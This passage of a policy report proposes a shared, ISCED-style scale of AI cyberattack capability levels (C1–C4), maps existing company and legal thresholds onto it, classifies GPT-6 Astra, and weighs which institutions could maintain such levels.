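| Test of the learner, which ISCED leaves out | Capability test | AI levels would depend on it |
| Access to further study | Access to the model | Developers usually decide who may use a model |
| National mapping | Table that places company and legal thresholds on the shared levels | Many thresholds do not describe an ability |
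| Code 999 for pupils without a level | Code for untested models | An untested model may be dangerous |

Training compute can matter less in an AI classification than years of schooling do in ISCED, because testers can check for a dangerous ability directly, if imperfectly. The drawback is that the levels would depend most on tests of ability, which ISCED avoids using.

ISCED classifies levels and fields separately, so a physics degree and a history degree can both be at level 6 but have different field codes. AI needs a similar separation because models' abilities are uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as "jagged". On a framework covering ten cognitive domains, current models did well in mathematics and general knowledge but poorly in long-term memory. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent overall, which is little guide to its ability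 in any one domain.

A shared scale should therefore give each model separate levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. If a model were at level 3 for cyberattacks and level 1 for biological weapons, an average of 2 would hide the ability that mattered most.

### Four levels for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the easiest domain to start with because testers can build networks for models to attack. The letter C marks the domain, which also helps to prevent confusion with levels of safeguards. These are the main criteria, all of which a model must meet:

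| Level | What the model achieves | Class of target | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | At most, help with parts of an attack | Any | A person plans the attack and connects the steps |
| C2 | A whole attack, from first access to final goal | Small company network with weak defences and known ways in | None once the model has its goal |
| C3 | A whole attack by a route the model finds itself | Company network with strong security controls and no way in left on purpose | None once the model has its goal |
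| C4 | Whole attacks on several different kinds of target | Fully hardened systems, with defenders responding | None once the model has its goal |

C1 includes models that give no useful help, so every tested model has a level. An untested model gets a 9, as in ISCED.

Test networks for C2 and C3 already exist. "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed, would serve for C2. It takes place on about 20 machines in four connected subnetworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Zero Energy, the harder network that both Astra models defeated, would serve for C3. C4 would need a new kind of test, because the institute's networks have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

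The remaining criteria help an assessor to check a result and to see where each level ends:

| Level | Subsidiary criteria | Entry condition | Upper boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | None | Completes no whole attack without help |
| C2 | Uses under 100 million tokens and finishes within two days | Passes a short test of separate hacking skills | Cannot complete an attack on a C3 network |
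| C3 | Costs under $1,000 and finishes within a day | Has completed an attack of C2 difficulty | Succeeds on only one kind of target, or only when nobody is defending it |
| C4 | Costs under $10,000 and finishes within a week | Meets C3 | Succeeds only against the kinds of target in the C4 tests |

Cost and time are subsidiary because a model does not become less capable when its developer raises the price. They still matter because more people can afford a cheap attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A model that took a month and spent $1 million on the same attack would still be at C3, but the assessor would note the unusual time and cost.

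Training compute could become a subsidiary criterion later, but only after assessors have classified enough models to find out how much compute models at each level usually need. Until then, a model's entry should record its training compute, but this should not affect its level.

C4 has an upper boundary so that the top level does not cover everything beyond it. Pistillo notes that researchers have criticised company thresholds for being open-ended. A model that went well beyond the C4 tests, for instance by taking over several national power grids at once, would stay at C4 only until someone defined a higher level.

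### Placing existing thresholds on the scale

A mapping would leave each company's and government's categories as they are and add the nearest shared level:

| Existing category | Nearest shared level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Upper part of C2 | Covers "reasonably hardened" targets, which are harder than weak ones |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | C3 or C4 | Has two alternative definitions |
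| OpenAI legal Tier 1, May 2026 | C1 | Covers help with known methods |
| OpenAI legal Tiers 2 and 3, May 2026 | As for High and Critical | Very similar wording |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | C2, provisionally | Depends on expected harm, but Anterola and colleagues consider it close to High |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Blank | No cyber threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Blank | Concerns general capability, presumed from compute |
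| EU Code of Practice, cyber offence | Blank | Leaves companies to define the tiers |
| California SB 53, frontier model | Blank | Set in compute |
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | Blank | Set in deaths, injuries and damage |

Much like the German *Diplom*, OpenAI's Critical threshold is at two levels because one name covers two things. The part of the definition about a new kind of attack on hardened targets is close to C3. The part about unknown flaws in many real systems is closer to C4, although it does not mention defenders who fight back.

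High is less certain. In a separate post about preparing for such models, OpenAI described High as including "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A model that could do this might be nearer to C3 than C2. The mapping therefore needs to identify the OpenAI text it is based on and include the publication date. It will also need updating when OpenAI replaces its current framework, which Constantin reports the company is rewriting.

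Half of the rows are blank, which means that a model's cyber level can't be inferred from its legal category. The laws do cover cyberattacks, as OpenAI's legal tiers show. A regulator could fill its own blank by naming a shared level in guidance, for example by advising companies to start their second tier at C2.

The scale also gives a level to models whose developers have no cyber threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would be at C2 or higher.

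### Borderline models

One completed attack would be enough to show that a model can do what C2 or C3 requires, even if the model fails most of the time, because an attacker can keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, so ten attempts at that price would cost $1,680.

Showing that a model has not reached a level takes more work. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail 20 attempts in a row in 36 per cent of tests, but 60 in a row in only about 5 per cent. Assessors could therefore rule out a level after 60 straight failures with a good setup. At $168 each, 60 runs would cost about $10,000, although failed runs may cost more because the model keeps trying until it reaches a limit.

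A weak model shouldn't need the 60 runs of the full test. OpenAI first uses tests that take fewer resources and can help rule out a threshold, although passing them does not prove that a model has reached it. The shared scale could also start with short tests. A model that clearly failed them would stay at its current level, and one that passed would go on to the full test.

Some models would fall in between, because they have not completed an attack but have done too well for the next level to be ruled out. They would keep the level they had demonstrated and receive a plus sign, so C2+ would mean "at least C2, with C3 not ruled out". A regulator could then require C3 safeguards for all C2+ models, much as OpenAI treated Astra as Critical in August before it was sure. Developers would have a reason to pay for better tests, because they could remove the plus sign without moving up only by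 providing convincing evidence that the model fails at the next level.

The drawback is that a cautious assessor could give nearly every new model a plus sign. If that happened, a regulator would learn very little from the sign, and the short tests would need to get better at excluding weak models.

### Models that change after release

An AI model's level can become outdated without anyone retraining the model. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation. Working continuously might let an agent complete attacks that the model could not complete in a single session, but someone would have to test whether it does.

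Three rules would cover most changes:

- A retrained model, or a product that gives a model important new tools, gets its own entry. It keeps the original model's level, with a plus sign, until someone has tested it.
- A level can go up as soon as anyone demonstrates a higher ability in a way that others can check, even if the developer had nothing to do with it.
- A level can go down only after a full set of new tests, with tools at least as good as those that produced the higher level.

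The rules make it easier to raise a level than to lower it because a test can miss an ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, since better tools and prompts could bring out more. It also records foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. An entry in the shared classification could list these conditions too, so that a hospital or regulator would know when to stop relying on the entry.

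Small updates would cause arguments, because a developer that changes a model every week cannot run 60 long attacks each time. Accepting the short tests for minor changes would be reasonable if the developer kept a public list of those changes and an outsider repeated the full tests from time to time.

### A code for release and evidence

Like an ISCED code, an AI code could have three digits. They would give the level, who has access to the model, and how strong the evidence is:

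| Digit | Second digit: who can use the model | Third digit: evidence for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own staff | Developer's statement, with few or no results |
| 2 | Vetted users | Developer's published tests |
| 3 | Any customer, with safeguards | Outside tests that leave a main criterion in doubt |
| 4 | Any customer, without safeguards | Outside tests that meet every main criterion |
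| 5 | Anyone, by downloading it | Not used |

The second digit shows how the model is released, using the same five categories as Anterola and colleagues' harm estimates. A C3 model that only staff can use would be coded C31, followed by the evidence digit. If the developer let anyone download it, the code would start with C35.

Separating ability from access also fits how many companies already make decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds" from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment. Enabling capability thresholds identify abilities that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards. The other thresholds determine whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place. A shared level could replace the enabling capability thresholds.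 The second digit would provide some of the information needed to apply the other thresholds, but it would not show how well the safeguards worked.

A higher number means "worse" in only some positions of the code. A 4 in the middle means wide access without safeguards, while a 4 at the end means good evidence. Readers could misread codes this compact, so a public register would need to print the meaning of each number beside the code.

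### Classifying GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good model to try because both its developer and outsiders have tested it for cyberattacks.

Astra appears to meet the entry condition for C3. Irregular gave it ten long scenarios that test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, including recovering from mistakes. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, with an average success rate of 59 per cent. The scenarios seem close enough to a C2 network to serve as a substitute, though they are not identical to one.

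The strongest evidence for C3 itself is Astra's unaided success on Zero Energy. OpenAI also found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Those two targets were not whole networks, so these results alone would not be enough for C3, but they make it less likely that Astra's success was specific to the UK network.

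C3 requires a whole attack, but the setup error in the UK test gave Astra extra access at the start. The evidence digit should therefore be 3 rather than 4 until someone repeats the test without the error.

Astra would not be classified at C4, because the UK network had no active defenders and Astra solved none of the challenges in Elite, Irregular's hardest category. But neither set of tests shows how Astra would do in repeated attacks on several kinds of defended system, so the tests don't rule out C4, and Astra's code needs a plus sign.

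The entry would have changed four times in 2026, assuming that Astra had already reached C2 by August:

| Date | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in the unreleased model | C211+ |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and published some results | C312+ |
| 3 September | OpenAI released the model with safeguards | C332+ |
| 1 December | The AI Security Institute published its test | C333+ |

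The last two codes describe what ordinary customers could use. OpenAI also planned to give a small group of vetted testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, and that access would need a second entry with a 2 in the middle. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results came from this less restricted kind of access, so they are good evidence of Astra's level but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

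GPT-6.2 Astra would have a separate entry. Thesis9 reports that it took over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, at a median cost well within the usual range for C3. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so it would not be at C3 on this evidence. The scale separates Sol from the Astra models, as OpenAI's own levels do. This agreement supports the scale less than it seems to, because the imaginary C3 level was designed around the test that separated them.

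The number in C3 describes only what a model has done in tests. Some people would object that C3 makes Astra sound less dangerous than "Critical", OpenAI's highest level. But a government could start its strictest rules at C3, and that would be easy to defend for an ability like Astra's.

### Where the analogy fails

#### No agreed ladder

Pupils usually learn arithmetic before algebra, and a school can require them to pass one course before they start the next. AI models do not have to learn dangerous skills in any particular order. Irregular groups its 226 challenges on real software and hardware by how difficult it expects them to be, and the results do not form a neat ladder:

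| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's score rose slightly with each step up in difficulty until it fell to zero. Chance or poor predictions of difficulty may partly explain these results, but they are still a reason to doubt that a model at one level can do everything below it.

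An uneven model could therefore be hard to place. Suppose a model was excellent at hiding from defenders but could break only into weakly protected networks. It would be at C2, although it might do more damage to ordinary companies than a C3 model that defenders noticed within minutes. Astra has roughly the opposite profile. When Irregular tested it, it was much weaker at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Separate scores for each skill would show these differences better than a single level, but they would make the entry longer and less convenient.

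#### No completed qualification

An education programme has a planned end, and completing it determines a student's ISCED level until they gain a higher qualification. Finishing a model's training does not determine its level in the same way. The developer may stop because money or time has run out, or because the next version is ready, and no syllabus lists what the model should have learned by then.

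A capability test can show that a model did something on a particular day with particular tools, so it is more like one examination result than a diploma. A C3 entry could not establish that the model had mastered all the skills an attack requires, or that it lacked other dangerous skills the testers had not thought of.

#### Abilities and targets that move

Better software can raise an AI model's level, whereas a better textbook does not raise the level of an electrician's certificate. If anyone can download the model, no assessor can know about every tool people have connected to it.

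The targets also change. As defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, the strong controls of 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, and a model that could defeat them might no longer threaten a well-run company. A measure such as twelve years of schooling doesn't shift in this way. The scale would need to date the term "strong security controls" and list the defences it included, and C3 might not mean the same thing from one edition to the next.

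## Who could maintain shared AI levels and revise them in time?

If the meaning of C3 can shift between editions, someone has to date the definitions, replace outdated tests and settle disputes about borderline models. UNESCO and its statistics institute do this kind of work for ISCED, but no organisation does it for AI capability levels.

A custodian of shared AI levels would have a harder job than UNESCO has with ISCED. It would need a mandate that governments accept, access to models with their safeguards off, and a membership that includes the countries where companies build frontier models. It would also need enough independence to assign a model a higher level than its developer, or the developer's government, would like.

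### The candidates

| Candidate | Mandate | Access to models | Members | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes | Shares testing methods, with no power over members | Best of the public bodies, but depends on developers | A small group of governments, without China | Varies by country |
| OECD | Statistics and policy advice | None of its own | 38 mostly rich countries, without China | Good, though members must agree |
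| ISO/IEC | Voluntary international standards | None of its own | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Company experts do much of the drafting |
| European standards bodies | Standards that support EU law | None of their own | European countries | As for ISO/IEC |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarises evidence and cannot prescribe rules | None of its own | 40 experts from all regions | Good on paper |
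| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Industry standards, with unknown powers | Potentially the best | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Weak |

The network that ran the joint tests has the most relevant experience. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though many people still call it the network of AI safety institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the network's British member has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. An institute in that position might hesitate to publish a level that a developer disputes, because the developer could refuse access to its next model.

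The American member is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name since 2023. The change followed a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre still works on ordinary AI models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as the industry's main government contact for testing.

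The US centre is close to its government's commercial and political aims. In March, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas, which included encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to put three of the centre's senior officials under the White House's science and cyber directors. This might speed up decisions, but it would give other countries more reason to suspect that politics had influenced a model's level.

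The OECD has long experience of making national figures comparable, and it already has its own AI scales. It could plausibly maintain definitions and mappings, but it would need other bodies to test the models.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Unlike most other candidates, it includes both the United States and China, through their national standards bodies. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, and members review it at least every five years. That is too slow for tests of frontier models, though perhaps not for definitions. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. They could bring shared levels into European practice, but they missed an April 2025 deadline for their first AI standards.

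A UN body would have the broadest membership. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its reports are meant to inform governments without prescribing policy. UNESCO has the right experience with ISCED, but the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. A UN custodian might therefore include nearly every country but not the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

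Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which is based on a report by The Information. They are following the example of FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Unlike FINRA, which works under a federal regulator, it would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted some, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

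An industry body could start quickly and would know the models well, but its members would be writing rules for themselves. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Lehane (2026) of OpenAI likewise writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. Lehane wants industry standards to complement mandatory federal rules based on capability.

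Paying testers through a neutral organisation would reduce one conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding, because companies now base their safety claims on tests they run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. The custodian could then assign a tester to each model, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

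No candidate is strong in every column of the table. The most promising arrangement is probably for the government institutes to run the tests and a body with wider membership to maintain the definitions.

### What governments and companies proposed in autumn 2026

| Date | Initiative | Shared capability levels? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 September | US–China talks | No | Telling each other about serious AI incidents |
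| 21 September | OpenAI's plan for international standards | Common measurements, but no set of levels | Automated AI research, human oversight and incidents |
| 29 September | White House Joint Commitment | No common scale | Internal controls and independent audits |
| 12 October | UK institute's plan | No | Technical practices and safeguards during development |

OpenAI's plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, comes closest to a shared scale. It calls for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards would apply to frontier models, identified by capability benchmarks. They would also measure how much research happens inside an AI company without people, and specify which automated research should trigger immediate human review.

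The United States would lead the work through CAISSI, with institutes in ten other countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The plan rules out using the standards as licences or mandatory reviews before release. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law.

The plan includes common levels for the severity of incidents. These are easier to agree on than capability levels because investigators can look at what happened. But they can't replace capability levels, because a modest model with careless security could cause a severe incident and a model able to break into hardened networks might never cause one.

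US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed having their governments notify each other when an AI incident reached the level of a national security risk, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). To use such a channel, both countries would need a similar idea of which incidents are that serious, but they would not have to agree about any model's abilities.

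Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points focus on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists oversight by company boards. The controls include monitoring what models can do, but each company appears free to choose its own measure. An auditor could therefore confirm that two companies had followed their own rules without learning which one had the more dangerous model.

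The UK plan is about how companies develop AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risk management practices have fallen behind, partly because risks now appear during development, before release. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers and does not seek to make them compulsory, though they could later inform formal standards. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at ways to identify and report AI incidents and near misses.

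Some groundwork for comparable tests has also begun. NIST has published a draft guide to evaluating uplift (how much a model improves a person's ability to do something) and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. If a standards body adopted shared levels, Appia could plausibly write the detailed checks for them.

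### How fast can the law change?

ISCED had its first major revision after about two decades and its second 14 years later. AI tests become outdated much sooner. A model first took over the UK institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had taken over its hardest network.

Thresholds in law can also become outdated quickly. The US government first used the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025.

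Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold used to identify high-risk models and add to the benchmarks and indicators. It does this through a delegated act, a rule adopted under powers in an existing law, so no new law is needed. Reasons for a change listed in the article include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

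California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the legislature any recommended changes. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered.

Suppose researchers showed in February 2027 that the EU and California compute thresholds were both far too high. If the Commission took four months to draft a delegated act, the new EU threshold could apply by September, or by December if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. California's department might not report the problem until the end of the year. If the legislature then passed an ordinary bill in autumn 2028, it would take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the discovery.

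Shared levels could make some of these changes easier. The Commission could plausibly add a level such as C3 to its indicators, and California's department would have an international standard to consult. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A federal standard that used the shared levels might therefore satisfy those duties in all three states without each rewriting its law.

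### Slow definitions, fast tests

Even the EU's procedure is too slow for replacing a leaked test. A custodian could avoid this problem by keeping the definitions of the levels separate from the tests for them:

| | Level definitions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Example | C3: completes a whole attack, by a route it finds itself, on a company network with strong security controls | Three simulated networks, with fixed rules on tools, tokens and number of runs |
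| Who approves a change | Governments | Technical committee of testing institutes |
| Planned review | Every three years | Every six months |
| Reason for an early change | A dangerous ability that no level covers | A leak, a faulty test, or scores too high to separate models |

A law would refer to a level, such as C3, and assessors would check for it using the current edition of the test. If the answers leaked, the committee could withdraw the test within a week without a parliamentary vote.

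ISCED already works a little like this, since countries update their mappings every year while the levels stay the same. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases is an even closer precedent. Governments adopted its tenth revision in 1990 and its eleventh in 2019, but the organisation gave COVID-19 a code in early 2020 without waiting for a new revision, using a block of codes reserved for emergencies. An AI classification could reserve codes in the same way and let the technical committee create a provisional level that expired after a year unless governments confirmed it.

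New tests must not accidentally change what the levels mean. Before introducing a new edition of the tests, testers could run both the old and new editions on the same 12 reference models. If the new edition assigned each of 11 models the same level as the old one did, the committee could publish it with an explanation of the twelfth result. If it put five models a level lower, it would probably be too hard, and the committee should correct it before publishing it. Otherwise, those models would suddenly seem safer only because the tests had changed, much as Austrian women seemed to have become more educated.

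The committee would have power because making a test harder would leave more models without safeguards. Governments could limit this power by requiring the committee to publish the comparison and letting any member challenge it. Emergency withdrawals would have to be exempt, since using a test known to have leaked is worse than briefly having no test. Models would keep their old levels until a replacement test was ready.

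### The definitions age too

One objection to this design is that a definition containing a term such as "strong security controls" goes out of date even if every test is new. Anthropic, for example, revised the definition in its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026.

The custodian would have to either keep the 2026 list of controls, which would make C3 stable but less and less relevant, or update the list so that C3 always described a threat to a well-protected company. With an updated list, a model that had not changed might fall from C3 to C2 only because companies had improved their security.

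Including the edition in the code would show which one was used. The same model could correctly be rated C3 under the 2026 edition and C2 under the 2029 edition. Standards writers already distinguish between dated references, which point to one edition, and undated ones, which point to the latest. A law with a dated reference would keep its meaning until lawmakers changed it. An undated reference would keep the law current, but a foreign committee could then in effect change national law.

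Editions would not help with a danger nobody had thought of or a model far beyond the top level. Governments would need an early review in those cases, and they might disagree for months about whether one was necessary. The objection is therefore partly right. AI definitions would probably need revision every few years, much more often than ISCED's, but they would still last longer than the tests.

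Basing the levels on compute would not make them last longer. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), supports an international reference band that begins at roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, combined with evidence of unusual ability and reviewed as algorithms improve. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the band would already miss them, however capable they were. OpenAI's perplexity proposal would account for better algorithms but not for reinforcement learning.

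### Secret tests

ISCED's critics can look up a programme's length and entry requirements, but nobody could publish the full contents of a biological weapons test, because the questions might help an attacker and would probably end up in training data. GCSP expects governments to classify some evaluations and scientists to standardise others for open use. A government might then have to accept a foreign model's level based on a test its own experts could not see.

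Institutes could check one another's tests without sharing questions. Suppose three institutes each built a secret test from the same public specification and ran it on the same ten reference models. If all three agreed on the level of nine of the models, outsiders would have good reason to trust any one of the tests. If one institute kept giving lower levels than the others, the institutes would know to look for the fault in its test.

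Having several governments' institutes test the same model would work best for cyberattacks, where an institute can see whether the model has taken over a network. For biological weapons, testers use indirect measures, and three tests could reach the same wrong result because they all omitted the same practical step. Developers would also have to give their models to several governments, which would increase the risk of theft. Many developers would probably refuse to give an unreleased model to a rival country's institute.

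### China's participation

A scale without China would leave out the makers of many of the most capable models that anyone can download. Western institutes could still test those models after release without the developers' permission, but they could not learn about a dangerous ability before release or test models that Chinese companies kept private.

GCSP finds that several countries have similar concerns about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The Shanghai framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, and a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems. But it is much harder to agree that a particular Chinese or American model poses one of these dangers than to agree on a list of them.

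China would have little reason to accept levels from a process led by CAISSI, which has promoted American AI and tracked competition with China. OpenAI says the standards should not favour any country, but it also wants the United States to lead the work. ISO and IEC would be more neutral bodies to maintain the definitions. The United States and China could each begin by publishing how their own thresholds map to the shared levels and by testing openly available models from both countries, so neither would have to hand over a secret model.

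### National control

Governments may also resist publishing a level because it could expose what they know. If an institute discovers that a model can break into military systems, its government may want to fix those systems, or use the model itself, before telling anyone. A custodian could allow a government to delay publication for a limited time, such as 90 days, but other members could not easily tell whether that government was hiding a result for longer.

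Governments could more easily keep control over the consequences of a level. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI, so there is some demand for cooperation. But many of the same governments would probably reject an institution that could stop a national company from releasing a model. A custodian that only assigned levels would leave them more control. Even then, a government with a leading AI company might prefer no official level to one that revealed to its rivals how capable the company's newest model was.
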